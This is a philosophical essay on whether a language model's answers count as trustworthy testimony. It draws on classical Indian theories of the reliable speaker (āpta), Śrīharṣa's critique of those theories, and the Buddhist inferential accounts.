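# When a Language Model's Assertions Should Count as Trustworthy Testimony

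## What is testimony, and why ask whether a model gives it?

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, considered as a way for the hearer to come to know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the term covers every occasion on which one person tells another something, not just statements in court. Most people know their own date of birth only in this way, an example Robin K. Hill gives in Communications of the ACM, along with the man on the corner who gives directions to a restaurant. Hill observes that people say "I know" in such cases without a second thought, although they also tell each other falsehoods all the time. Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has to explain both facts.

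Indian philosophers worked on the problem of testimony for well over a thousand years. In Europe, David Hume and Thomas Reid disagreed about it in the eighteenth century, but little specialised literature followed until the 1990s. Freschi (2017), in *There is only “Philosophy”*, credits a 1994 volume, *Knowing from Words*, with starting the modern field. Its editors, Bimal Krishna Matilal and Arindam Chakrabarti, had persuaded well-known analytic philosophers to write on a subject that was marginal in their own tradition, though central in India.

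People now ask language models many of the questions they once asked a doctor or a teacher. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Yam and colleagues (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but an answer can be helpful, or seem so, and still be wrong.

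One such user has two medicines in front of her and asks an assistant (a language model set up to answer questions in conversation) whether she can take them together. The assistant replies, "There is no known interaction." She has no medical training, the pharmacy has closed, and she cannot check the answer herself. Should she believe it?

### Assertion, warrant and defeat

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge", which would normally be an assertion, with the question "Is there a beer in the fridge?" and the command "Put a beer in the fridge!" A speaker can also utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella sellers in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but does not claim that it is. Philosophers disagree about what else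 assertion requires. On one influential view, the speaker commits herself to the truth of what she says, and Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that she must do so by explicitly presenting the proposition as true.

Assertion and testimony are closely related but not identical. If Bill announces that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room, he has asserted it but has not told Lisa. Some philosophers require even more for testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out C. A. J. Coady's definition, which requires that the statement be evidence and that the speaker offer it as evidence. The speaker must also have the competence, authority or credentials to state the thing truly, and must address people who need evidence on an open question. Critics reply that a man who tells his friends that humans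 spontaneously combust all the time has surely testified, even if his friends know he is hopeless on the subject and so gain no evidence. The objection is a good one, because a definition that requires competence makes it impossible to ask whether someone who gave testimony was competent.

Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the first, a speaker testifies when she reasonably intends to convey some information by what she communicates. In the second, a hearer must reasonably take the communication as conveying that information, whatever the speaker intended. A diary that its author never meant anyone to read could be testimony only in the second sense. The second sense may also cover the reply to the woman with the medicines, since she takes it as information. But this sense still requires an act of communication, and whether a model performs one is part of the question.

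Warrant is what makes a person right to hold a belief, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose two travellers believe that the train leaves at nine, one because she read the timetable and the other because he guessed. Even if the train does leave at nine, only the first has warrant. She would still have it if the railway had changed the schedule overnight and her belief were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treat "warranted" and "justified" as interchangeable, while Alvin Plantinga kept "warrant" for the property that turns a true belief into knowledge. The looser sense, justification, suits a hearer who has to decide what to believe before she can find out whether it is true.

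A defeater is information that removes the warrant a belief would otherwise have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with the example of someone who reaches for a bowl marked "sugar", tastes salt in the coffee, and is no longer justified in thinking that the bowl holds sugar. Other defeaters undermine the reason for a belief without showing that it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of an observer who sees a widget that looks blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

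The woman with the medicines could encounter either sort of defeater. A package leaflet that lists an interaction would count against the answer. Learning that the assistant relied on a ten-year-old drug list would weaken her reason for believing the answer, though the answer might still be correct. Epistemologists also speak of normative defeaters, which are doubts a person ought to have given her evidence, whether or not she has them. A user who has seen the same assistant get several doses wrong has a normative defeater even if she still trusts it.

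### A source that cannot fail

Classical Indian philosophers discussed testimony using the concept of a pramāṇa, or knowledge source, which is a process, such as perception or inference, that by definition yields true cognition. Their term for language as such a source is śabda, literally "word" or "sound", which translators usually render as "testimony". Freschi points out that the English word implies a witness (*testis* in Latin), which some Indian schools consider unnecessary, and prefers "linguistic communication as an instrument of knowledge".

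A pramāṇa, or knowledge source, is by definition never wrong. *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that "no knowledge source ever generates a false belief". This differs from ordinary English, in which perception can mislead and testimony can be false. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake has had no perception of a snake in this sense, only something that imitates one. Likewise, a false statement is only apparent testimony, even though a hearer can understand it perfectly well (otherwise she could never find out that it was false). A lucky guess does not qualify either, because although it is true, it did not arise in the right way.

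If 99 of every 100 entries in a drug reference are right, an English-speaking epistemologist would call it a reliable source that erred once. A classical Indian epistemologist would say that the correct entries with the right origin gave the reader knowledge, and that the wrong one only seemed to. Both descriptions fit the same error rate, but the Indian one makes it harder to infer "this answer is knowledge" from "this source is usually right". It also leaves the reader with a practical problem, because an entry that gives knowledge and one that only seems to may look exactly alike on the page.

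Several schools recur in the Indian debate, and all their dates are approximate. Nyāya, a school of logic and debate whose root text took shape in the first centuries CE, accepts testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right and ties it to the āpta, a reliable speaker who knows the matter and wants to convey it truthfully. Mīmāṃsā, the school of Vedic interpretation, has an older root text, perhaps from the last centuries BCE. It reached its philosophical height in the seventh century CE with Kumārila and Prabhākara, who held that the Veda has authority but no author. Vaiśeṣika, a school of metaphysics about as old as Nyāya, classed learning from words as a form of inference. So did the Buddhist epistemologists, chiefly Dignāga around 500 CE and Dharmakīrti about a century later, who also rejected the authority of the Veda. Advaita Vedānta, the non-dualist school, held that what people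 ordinarily call knowledge is illusory from the standpoint of spiritual knowledge. Its most famous teacher, Śaṅkara, wrote in the eighth century.

### How a model comes to produce an answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that text well. It produces an answer by selecting a next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. After this first stage a model will continue text of any sort, so developers train it further, starting by having it imitate example dialogues. Then people or an automatic grader (a second model, or a program that checks a solution against the correct one) compare or rate its answers, and the developers adjust the numbers to make highly rated kinds of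 answer more likely. These later stages use far less text than the first but can still determine how the model answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traced the standard reply in which chatbots deny being conscious. That reply was almost absent from the initial text but common in the small set of example dialogues, and training on preferences then suppressed the remaining answers that affirmed consciousness.

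Further influences enter when somebody asks a question. The operator, the company or service that offers the assistant to the public, places its own instructions ahead of the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. These might be to keep to plain language or to refer anyone with chest pain to a doctor. Many assistants also search the web or a database and add the passages they retrieve to the same text, so the model's answer depends on those passages as well as on the question. "There is no known interaction" might therefore be a near copy of a line in a current drug reference, or it might equally be a sentence that fits because many like it followed similar questions in the training text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model's outputs as "synthesized continuations conditioned on text and decoding dynamics", which are often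 correct but are not the product of a system that forms beliefs. This is a fair description of the machinery, but the claim about belief is a philosophical one that the machinery alone does not establish.

### Three questions in one

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already tend to treat such a system as an informant, someone whose word they take up and engage with, rather than as a mere source of information like a thermometer. It notes that they do so when the subject is facts or reasoning, but stop when the system's output concerns its own inner states. Treating the system as an informant conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the output is an assertion by anyone, whether its source is reliable, and whether this hearer has warrant, meaning that she is entitled to believe it.

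The reply about the medicines has the grammar of an assertion, but so do the words "it is raining" in the remark about umbrella sellers. If somebody is asserting that there is no known interaction, it could be the model, the operator, the editors of whatever drug reference the assistant retrieved, or, as Hill suggests, the whole collective of people whose writing went into the training text. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rule out the model on the ground that whatever asserts must be open to sanction by those it deals with. They also discuss people who use an AI system to make assertions by proxy. A pharmacy chain that offers the assistant under its own name might be doing that. One reason to care who is asserting, given in the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, is that a person who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it. The question therefore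 bears on whom the woman could blame if the answer turned out wrong, but settling it would not tell her whether the answer is right.

Whether a source is reliable is a separate question from whether it makes assertions. A thermometer is usually correct without asserting anything, while a careless pharmacist makes assertions that are wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy even allows that a testifier could be "a reliable robot lacking freedom", in which case the hearer would not have to fear deliberate deceit. Reliability in the woman's case depends on what counts as the source, since the same model may do well with a current drug database attached and badly without it. It also depends on the topic, since success with common pairs of medicines might not extend to rare ones.

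"There is no known interaction" is a claim about the state of medical knowledge. It could be true of two medicines that do harm together, if nobody has studied the pair. So a source could be excellent at reporting what the literature contains and still not tell her what she wanted to know, which is whether the combination is safe.

Whether a hearer is entitled to believe an assistant depends at least partly on what she has reason to think about it and whether she has a defeater. Reductionists say she needs grounds for trust that don't themselves come from testimony, while anti-reductionists say she may believe what she hears unless something counts against it. Denying that models can make assertions doesn't settle this dispute. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) concludes that present-day language models cannot make assertions, but explicitly leaves the dispute about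 the hearer open because its conclusion is about the speaker.

The hardest question is whether a hearer's warrant depends only on her own reasons for trust or also on the source. In a pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilma hears from Fred, whom she rightly regards as reliable, that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this, while in the other he has, for once, made it up, and it happens to be true. Everything on Wilma's side is the same in both cases, but she seems to know only in the first. Similarly, suppose two women get the same true answer from two assistants with the same track record. One assistant took the answer from an up-to-date interaction table, and the other generated a plausible sentence that happened to be right. If warrant depends only on the hearer, both women are equally entitled to their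 belief. If it also depends on the source, the second woman is less entitled to hers, and she can't tell this from the answer.

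## What makes a speaker reliable, according to Nyāya?

If a hearer's warrant depends partly on her source, a theory of testimony has to explain what a good source is. Gautama, the traditional author of Nyāya's root text, the *Nyāya-sūtra* (c. 200 CE), defines śabda in aphorism 1.1.7 as the instruction of an āpta, a reliable speaker. Since a pramāṇa is never wrong, this definition must pick out speakers who cannot be saying something false about the matter at hand, not just people who are usually right.

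Vātsyāyana, the first known commentator (c. 450 CE), requires an āpta to have "the direct knowledge of an object" and a desire to communicate the object just as the speaker knows it, as translated by Gangopadhyaya (1967) in *Nyaya philosophy*. He connects the word āpta with āpti, "attainment". Someone directly acquainted with a thing has, in a sense, attained it, and an āpta acts on the basis of that acquaintance. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, notes that Vātsyāyana adds a third feature, compassion towards living beings, when he defends the Veda in his comment on a later aphorism, 2.1.68.

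Anyone can meet this standard. Vātsyāyana says that it applies equally to a seer, a noble and a barbarian, by which he means someone outside Vedic society. Whether a speaker meets it depends on her relation to the thing she is talking about, not on her rank or general learning. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* adds that in ordinary matters the speaker needs no special expertise. For example, a flatmate who has just looked in the fridge is an āpta about whether there is beer in it.

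Vātsyāyana brings up a speaker's compassion when he discusses teachings about matters that ordinary people cannot check. A hearer may well wonder why someone who knew such things would share them, or share them honestly, and compassion supplies a reason. It therefore seems to be mainly a reason to expect honesty. A speaker can be honest without it, since a pharmacist who dislikes her customers can still tell them the truth, and Vātsyāyana leaves it out when he defines the āpta under 1.1.7. Compassion may also affect what a speaker chooses to mention. For example, a pharmacist who cares about the woman with the two medicines will think to ask whether she takes a third.

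### Four conditions and the defects that break them

Around 900 CE, Vācaspati Miśra explained which unreliable speaker each word of Vātsyāyana's definition excludes. Munsi (2017), in *Śrīharṣa Miśra’s critique of Trustworthiness*, follows the scholar Prabal Kumar Sen in presenting the result as four conditions, each with the defects that violate it. The examples in the table are modern.

| The speaker must | Defects that prevent it | Example |
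|---|---|---|
| know the matter at first hand | ignorance, error | A pharmacist has never looked up this pair of medicines, or has misread the entry. |
| want to tell it without distortion | lack of compassion, selfishness, wish to mislead | She knows of an interaction but wants to make the sale. |
| make the effort to say it | laziness | She means to mention the interaction and never gets round to it. |
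| be able to speak properly | carelessness, faulty speech organs | She names the wrong medicine, or mumbles "fifteen" so that it sounds like "fifty". |

Vācaspati goes through Vātsyāyana's description of a reliable speaker phrase by phrase, explaining whom each part excludes. The speaker tells the thing "as seen", which excludes a person who knows the truth but teaches the opposite from envy. The phrase about the desire to make it known excludes the uncaring and the selfish. Vācaspati takes the next word, which means "prompted", to require that this desire has produced an actual effort, which excludes the lazy. Finally, he considers someone who meets all these conditions but cannot form the sounds of speech. He excludes this person by reading "instructor" as someone with a proper command of articulation. Munsi observes that this last condition is not explicit in Vātsyāyana, and it does seem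 a lot to infer from one noun.

Among these defects, error and the wish to mislead lead to false statements, while laziness and indifference lead mostly to silence. A lazy or uncaring person who knows the truth may say nothing, which leaves the hearer uninformed but not deceived. Partial answers can still do harm, even when they are true. If a pharmacist warns a customer of one drug interaction but can't be bothered to mention a second, the customer may come to harm although everything the pharmacist said was true.

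According to Das, Udayana, a Nyāya philosopher of about 975 CE, held that a speaker free of all these defects may still not be reliable, because knowledge requires good qualities in its causes as well as the absence of bad ones. The Mīmāṃsā philosophers argued that freedom from defects is sufficient. Since they held that the Veda has no author, they could not attribute its reliability to anyone's knowledge or goodwill, only to the absence of anyone's ignorance or malice. A talking clock also has no wish to inform or mislead anyone, so it raises the same question of whether freedom from defects is enough.

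### How direct must direct acquaintance be?

If only an eyewitness can be an āpta, very few people are reliable about much. Das gives the example of a palaeontologist who has never seen a dinosaur but has drawn many good inferences about them from fossils. On the strict reading of Vātsyāyana, she is not a reliable speaker about dinosaurs. A pharmacist is also not reliable about most drug interactions, since she has read about them but has seldom seen one.

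Later commentators avoided this result by loosening the condition. Uddyotakara did so first, in about 600 CE, when he commented on the next aphorism, 1.1.8, in which Gautama divides testimony into statements about perceptible things and statements about imperceptible ones. Uddyotakara explained the division by how the speaker knew the thing, by perception in the first case and by inference in the second, so he already counted people who know by inference as reliable speakers. Bhaṭṭa Jayanta stated the point explicitly in about 875 CE. Picascia (2023), in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, cites Jayanta's remark that no rule limits the āpta to what he has perceived, and that a person who teaches what he has established by inference or similar means is still an āpta.

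Vācaspati kept Vātsyāyana's phrase "directly acquainted" but took it to describe someone who has ascertained a thing by a firm knowledge source. The things he had in mind were those that help people gain benefits and avoid harms. The palaeontologist qualifies on this reading. It is a strained account of what Vātsyāyana meant, since the word "direct" no longer adds anything, but a much more plausible account of reliability. A hearer needs the speaker to have really found the thing out, and good inference from fossils is a way of doing that.

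The loosened condition matters even more for statements that pass from one person to another. When a villager sees that a bridge is down and tells a carter, who then tells a merchant, the strict reading rules out the carter as a source because he has not seen the bridge himself. Freschi contrasts this with Islamic thought, in which scholars accepted and praised chains of transmission, and she suggests that the Nyāya difficulty may have to do with memory. Each person in a chain has to remember what the previous one said, and Nyāya philosophers did not count memory as a knowledge source because it only brings back what a person has already learned.

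If this was their reason, it would also rule out the villager, who relies on memory by the time he reaches the carter, and any eyewitness who isn't describing events as they unfold. Nyāya philosophers could allow that memory preserves knowledge without producing it, and a chain of testimony requires only that. Gangopadhyaya reports that Vācaspati allows a speaker's knowledge to come from any of the pramāṇas, which in Nyāya are perception, inference, comparison and testimony. On this view, the carter can be an āpta about the bridge because he learned about it from another āpta.

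Uddyotakara traced what speakers convey back to an original perception or inference, so a rumour with no such source would not qualify, however many honest people repeated it. Longer chains of speakers are also less reliable, because all four conditions must hold at each step. If five people each independently pass a message on correctly 95% of the time, it gets through all five intact only about 77% of the time.

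### What the sentence and the hearer must contribute

Even a reliable speaker can fail to convey anything if the sentence is defective. Picascia lists three conditions that it has to meet:

- Syntactic expectancy (ākāṅkṣā) means that the words need one another to complete their sense, as "bring" needs an object. The string "cow, horse, man, elephant" fails because none of its words calls for any other.
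- Semantic fitness (yogyatā) means that the things the words stand for can go together. A stock example of failure is "He waters the plants with fire", which is grammatical but describes something nobody can do.
- Proximity (saṃnidhāna) means that the words come close enough together for a hearer to connect them. Someone who says "bring" in the morning and "the cow" in the afternoon has not asked anybody for a cow.

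On the usual understanding, a sentence can be semantically fit without being true. Its parts only need to be compatible in the light of experience, so "He waters the plants with milk" is fit even if he uses water. Gaṅgeśa, who began the "new" phase of Nyāya in about 1325, defined fitness more strongly, as the absence of any knowledge that contradicts the sentence. This brings fitness much closer to truth but makes it harder for a hearer to recognise, because she would have to be sure that nobody knows anything that contradicts what she has heard. On the weaker and more usable definition, "There is no known interaction" meets all three conditions whether or not it is true.

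The hearer must know the language well enough to work out what the whole sentence means from its words. Munsi argues that the hearer's disposition also plays a crucial role in determining what testimony means and whether it is valid. He borrows an example from a fourteenth-century compendium in which a villager remarks that the sun has set. A courtesan takes this to mean that it is time for business, a thief that he can set out to steal, and a follower of the Veda that his evening duties are due. But all three have learned the same fact and inferred different things from it. If the thief is caught because the moon was full, his inference was wrong, but the villager's testimony was still true.

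### Śrīharṣa's attack on the definitions

Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century Advaita Vedānta philosopher, thought that nobody could define the reliable speaker (āpta). His *Sweets of Refutation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads as a defence of non-dualism, takes up the Nyāya philosophers' definitions of their main concepts and tries to show that every one fails. He had no better definitions and wanted none, because he aimed to show that the world of ordinary experience, including knowledge sources, cannot be defined and so has no ultimate reality. His argument about the āpta is a dialogue in which a Nyāya opponent keeps repairing the definition. Munsi follows it step by step, taking several illustrations from a modern Hindi commentary.

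The opponent first defines an āpta as someone who speaks of things as he has seen them. But a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver and says "This is silver" fits that definition, even though he is wrong. The opponent therefore adds that the speaker must have seen the thing through a genuine knowledge source. This also fails, because a man may know he is holding a shell and still call it silver, through a slip of the tongue or because he hopes to sell it.

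The next proposal is that an āpta speaks of things *exactly as* he has seen them through a knowledge source. This definition has difficulty with statements that have more than one part. Suppose someone knows that a lake is full of water and says, "The lake is full of water and fire." The first half of his sentence describes the lake exactly as he knows it to be, so he seems to fit the definition even though the second half is false.

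To exclude him, the opponent requires a reliable speaker to report everything he has seen, exactly as he saw it. But a person looking at a patch of ground may see a jar, a piece of cloth and a building, and say only that there is a jar. People nearly always know more about a scene than they mention, so hardly any speakers would count as reliable under this definition.

The opponent then replaces "all" with "only", so that an āpta is someone who speaks only of what he knows through a knowledge source. Śrīharṣa answers with Yudhiṣṭhira, the king in the *Mahābhārata* whose name was a byword for truthfulness. During the great war, Yudhiṣṭhira announced that Aśvatthāmā had been killed, "the man or the elephant", though he knew that the dead Aśvatthāmā was an elephant. His words were literally true, but he used them to let a father believe that his son was dead. If this one lapse disqualifies the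 most truthful of men, nobody will qualify as an āpta.

Finally, the opponent says that a person who describes a thing just as he has come to know it through a knowledge source is an āpta *in that matter*. Yudhiṣṭhira can then be reliable about everything except Aśvatthāmā. Śrīharṣa replies that the definition now applies only to this speaker, on this subject, in this sentence, and gives no general rule that would cover any other case.

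Some philosophers preferred to define testimony as the statement of a person free from defects, and Śrīharṣa raises three objections to that too. The first is that the definition excludes a defective speaker's statement even when it is true by accident. Such a speaker might mean to say "There is no jar" but say "There is a jar" by mistake, when there is in fact one, and a hearer who goes to fetch the jar will find it. The second objection is that nobody is free from every defect, as the case of Yudhiṣṭhira again shows. The third is that if the definition means freedom from some particular defect, such as the intention to deceive, it leaves out all the others, since an honest person may still be careless or mistaken.

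### Which objections stand

Śrīharṣa's examples of the mother-of-pearl and the dishonest seller do little damage to Vātsyāyana's account, which already required a speaker to have both knowledge and the wish to convey it faithfully. The examples show that neither requirement is enough without the other, and a Nyāya philosopher can agree. Vācaspati's fourth condition is there to rule out a different case, in which an honest seller says "silver" by a slip of the tongue.

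The better answer to the lake example is to assess each claim separately. If a lake has water but no crocodiles, a speaker who says it is full of both is an āpta about the water but not about the crocodiles, even though he put both into one sentence. The test of semantic fitness rules out "full of fire", since lakes do not burn, but it does not rule out the false claim about crocodiles. Assessing claims separately is sensible, but it makes reliability relative to a particular matter, which is the position that Śrīharṣa attacks at the end.

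Saying only "There is a jar on the ground" leaves things out without distorting them, and no Nyāya philosopher had asked for a complete inventory. But the objection still has some force. If there is a snake beside the jar and the hearer is about to sit down, the speaker should not stop at mentioning the jar. Vātsyāyana's definition does not settle which omissions count as failing to convey things as they are. His remark about compassion would help more here than anything in the definition.

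The case of Yudhiṣṭhira is a problem only for someone who treats reliability as a permanent status. Vātsyāyana, who was willing to call a barbarian an āpta, gave no sign of requiring a spotless record. On his terms, a thief who saw another man's theft and wants to report it truthfully is a reliable speaker about that theft. Munsi uses such a thief to object to the requirements of honesty and willingness, but the example is consistent with Vātsyāyana's account.

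"A person is an āpta on a matter if she knows it and faithfully conveys it" is a general rule, because it holds for any person and any matter. Śrīharṣa's complaint that "in that matter" destroys all generality is therefore weak as a point of logic. "A parent of a child" also relates each parent to a particular child, yet the word "parent" applies to many people.

However, the complaint is strong as an objection to how anyone could use the definition. If reliability is judged for a particular speaker on a particular question, a hearer can establish that the speaker is reliable only by establishing that she knows the answer. Since nobody can know what is false, this would already settle what the answer is, so reliability defined this way cannot be an independent sign of truth. Nyāya philosophers can reply that they were defining what makes testimony a source of knowledge, and that a hearer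 can gain knowledge from testimony without verifying that the conditions are met. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether a hearer must know that the speaker is reliable.

In practice, people consider someone reliable within a field, rather than on a single question or on everything. Freschi notes that a world expert in one science is not thereby an expert in science generally. It is hard for others to tell how far someone's knowledge extends, as Munsi shows with a story about two learners of German, one who knows 300 words and one who knows 3,000. The better student tests the weaker on a few words that all happen to be among the 300, and wrongly concludes that the other knows German well. Nyāya philosophers took a large risk of making the same kind of mistake. Freschi reports that they argued for the omniscience of the Veda's author because he had also composed the Āyurveda, the traditional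 science of medicine, which people could test. That argument requires reliability in medicine to extend to ritual and the afterlife, so its defenders cannot easily answer Śrīharṣa's objections by claiming only that a speaker is "reliable on this one matter".

The accidentally true statement about the jar raises a different problem. Early Nyāya philosophers could accept that the statement is not testimony and add that the hearer does not gain knowledge from it, because she was merely lucky. But Das finds that many of them, including Udayana, also defined knowledge as any true awareness that does not come from memory. By that definition, the hearer does know there is a jar. This contradicts their claim that her knowledge must come from a source that could not have led her wrong, so on this point Śrīharṣa had found a real inconsistency.

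Gaṅgeśa, two centuries later, largely conceded the point. On Das's reading, he accepted that lucky truths can be knowledge and that whether the hearer knows doesn't depend on the speaker's own grasp of the matter, even when the speaker means to lie but is mistaken and so tells the truth. Other scholars, including Stephen Phillips, interpret him differently. If Das is right, Gaṅgeśa removed the inconsistency by giving up much of the reason for asking who is an āpta. That would be a serious loss for a hearer deciding whom to believe, because a lucky truth about one jar gives her no reason to expect the same source's next statement to be true.

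### Knowledge, motive and delivery

The conditions that emerge from this argument concern the speaker's knowledge, motive and delivery. Acquaintance with the matter, on the strict or the loose reading, concerns knowledge. The undistorted wish to tell it, and the compassion that may lie behind that wish, concern motive. Clear and careful speech and the three conditions on the sentence concern delivery. Effort falls between motive and delivery, because laziness is a failing of the will that a hearer notices only when an answer is missing or incomplete. Vācaspati's scheme treats carelessness as a fault of speech, but carelessness can also cause errors before a person speaks, as when a pharmacist reads the wrong line of a table and then reports it clearly.

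Motive is the hardest of these to state exactly. Vātsyāyana describes it under 1.1.7 as a wish to convey the thing as the speaker has seen it, and under 2.1.68 as a wish to convey it as it is. These wishes are the same for someone who knows the matter, but they can differ for someone who is mistaken. Freschi imagines a man who believes that the Eiffel Tower is to his left, looks at his map, and tells a tourist, correctly, that it is to the right. If sincerity means saying what one takes to be true, he was insincere, but he wished to convey things as they are and did what the tourist wanted.

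A hearer who discovers that a statement was false cannot tell from the statement alone what went wrong. A pharmacist who wrongly says "There is no known interaction" may never have looked, may have wanted the sale, or may have meant to say "There is *a* known interaction." These faults need different remedies. Asking her to repeat herself might be enough if she misspoke. More study would help if she never looked, but it would not make her more honest if she wanted the sale.

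## Must the hearer first establish that the speaker is reliable?

A customer seldom knows whether her pharmacist has any of these faults, but she usually believes what the pharmacist tells her. Classical Indian philosophers disagreed about whether such a hearer learns anything. Vaiśeṣika and Buddhist philosophers held that people learn from words only by inference, and the Buddhists wanted the hearer to have evidence from outside the statement. Nyāya philosophers replied that a reliable speaker's words give knowledge even to a hearer who has never checked whether the speaker is reliable. Mīmāṃsā philosophers thought that a belief needs no support until something counts against it.

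### Testimony as a kind of inference

Freschi sets out the inferential account as a chain, which in shortened form runs:

1. X says that p.
2. X means that p.
3. X is reliable.
4. So p.

The hearer infers what X thinks from what X says, and then infers from this what is true. The inference depends mainly on the claim that X is reliable, which the hearer must already have established, usually from earlier occasions when X was right. If this account is correct, testimony is not a source of knowledge in its own right. Someone who hears a reliable person report a fire knows about it by inference, just like someone who sees smoke on a hill and concludes that there is a fire.

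The Vaiśeṣika version did not need to include the speaker's thought. Graheli (2017), in *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta*, reconstructs it from the main work of the Nyāya philosopher Jayanta, who presented his opponents' views at length before answering them. In this version, a word is a sign of a thing, much as smoke is a sign of fire. In both cases, a person perceives one thing and comes to know another that she does not perceive. To do this, she must already have learned a general connection between the two.

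Jayanta answered that words and things are not connected in the way this requires. Smoke and fire occur together on the hill, but the word "cow" is in somebody's mouth while the cow is on the ground. A word and its object need not exist at the same time either, since people still say "Yudhiṣṭhira" although the king is long gone. And a listener who knows the language can understand a newly composed verse, though she has never observed that verse alongside what it describes. Jayanta did allow that children use something like inference to learn which word goes with which thing. These are good objections to treating a sentence as a natural sign of a fact, but they don't apply to the four-line chain, because it depends on the speaker and not on any natural tie between sounds and things.

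Buddhist philosophers started from the speaker. Dignāga held that a hearer infers the truth of a statement from the speaker's trustworthiness, while Dharmakīrti held that an utterance is a sign only of what the speaker intends to say. The contrast with the Vaiśeṣika school narrowed over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both schools an inference from the speaker's trustworthiness. Śrīdhara, a later commentator on Vaiśeṣika, argued from the utterance to the speaker's state of mind and then, if the speaker is reliable, to the fact. Graheli does not find this two-step inference in Jayanta and thinks it developed after him.

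A branch of Mīmāṃsā, the followers of Prabhākara, applied the chain of inference to human speakers only. According to Freschi, they thought that language has a natural power to convey how things are, but that a hearer's suspicion of the speaker interrupts it. The hearer then runs quickly through the inference to settle her doubt. By then she already knows that p, so the sentence only repeats what she has inferred. This account seems to fit talk between strangers better than talk between friends, where the hearer may have no suspicion to remove.

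### From what people can check to what they cannot

Dignāga had to explain how anyone could know about heaven. A person who infers fire from smoke has seen the two together many times, but nobody in the debate had seen heaven. An opponent therefore objected that the word "heaven" gives a hearer only an idea in her own mind. Dignāga replied, in a very short verse, that the words of trustworthy people do not mislead about their objects, and that the knowledge a hearer gains from them is inferential. Picascia follows Helmut Krasser's reading of the verse, on which trustworthy people are as reliable about what others cannot verify as about what they can. The hearer reasons that the speaker has been right whenever anyone could check, and so is also right about heaven.

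People often trust a speaker on matters they can't check because she was right about matters they could. They do the same when they trust a language model with a hard question because it did well on test questions. The strength of this inference depends on why the speaker was right. If she was right because she is careful and honest, she may well be careful and honest about other matters too. But she may have been right because the checkable matters were easy, or because she knew that people would check.

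Nyāya philosophers reasoned the same way from the Āyurveda to the Veda. They argued that patients who follow the medical treatments recover, so the person who composed both works knew what he was talking about, and his statements about ritual and the afterlife deserve the same trust. Picascia reports Krasser's view that Dignāga based his inference on a Nyāya distinction between testimony about perceptible and imperceptible things. The two schools, bitter opponents on most questions, seem to have shared this reasoning but used it for different purposes. For Dignāga, the hearer comes to know through the inference, whereas a Nyāya philosopher used the success of medicine to confirm that what the Veda teaches is knowledge.

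Tillemans (1999), in *Scripture, Logic, Language*, shows how Dharmakīrti later refined the Buddhist version. Some things, such as vases, can be perceived. Others are hidden but can be proved from other facts, and Buddhists include the impermanence of things among these. The heavens and the detailed workings of karma are beyond both perception and ordinary proof, and a person may appeal to scripture only about these. Dharmakīrti criticized Mīmāṃsā philosophers for quoting scripture on questions that reasoning could settle, such as whether sound is permanent.

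A scripture must also pass three tests before anyone relies on it:

- Perception does not refute what it teaches about perceptible things.
- Ordinary inference does not refute what it teaches about things that are hidden but provable.
- Its teachings about inaccessible things do not contradict one another.

A cautious author could pass all three tests by saying very little that anyone can check. Tillemans takes the underlying argument to be inductive, so a scripture must have a record of being right, not just of escaping refutation. In an alternative version of the argument, Dharmakīrti used the four noble truths as that record. These are the Buddha's central teaching about suffering, its cause, its end and the way to end it. Dharmakīrti thought reasoning could establish them, and that someone who was right about them was worth believing on the rest.

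How well the argument works depends on which record it cites. Nyāya philosophers cite medicine, which an outsider can test more easily than the four noble truths that Buddhists cite, because a patient recovers or does not. But the noble truths are closer in subject to the religious claims they are supposed to support, so Buddhists have to extrapolate less from their weaker evidence.

An earlier Buddhist, Āryadeva, had made the argument in reverse. If the teachers of other schools are wrong about what people can work out for themselves, he argued, they must also be wrong about what people cannot. Mistakes on easier questions are a reason to stop relying on a teacher, but they do not show that her other claims are false, since an unreliable teacher can be right by luck or because she copied from a better one.

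### Dharmakīrti's two objections

Dharmakīrti's best-known work is an unfinished commentary on Dignāga. It contains the strictest criticism of Dignāga's inference that either school produced. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) reports that scholars still disagree about whether he lived in the sixth century or the seventh.)

He began with the difficulty of finding out whether anyone is trustworthy. People speak truly or deceitfully because of virtues and flaws in their minds, which nobody else can perceive. An observer has to infer them from what a person does and says. But "people can perform those actions at will and according to different motives" (in Picascia's translation). A swindler can look a customer in the eye, speak slowly, and admit to some small fault in the goods so that she will believe him about the rest. A dishonest person has a reason to learn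 any behaviour that people commonly take as a sign of honesty.

Dharmakīrti called a person's trustworthiness *durbodha*, which means something between "difficult to know" and "impossible to know". Picascia adds that much modern research in social psychology supports him, since people are poor at judging others' sincerity and competence from their behaviour.

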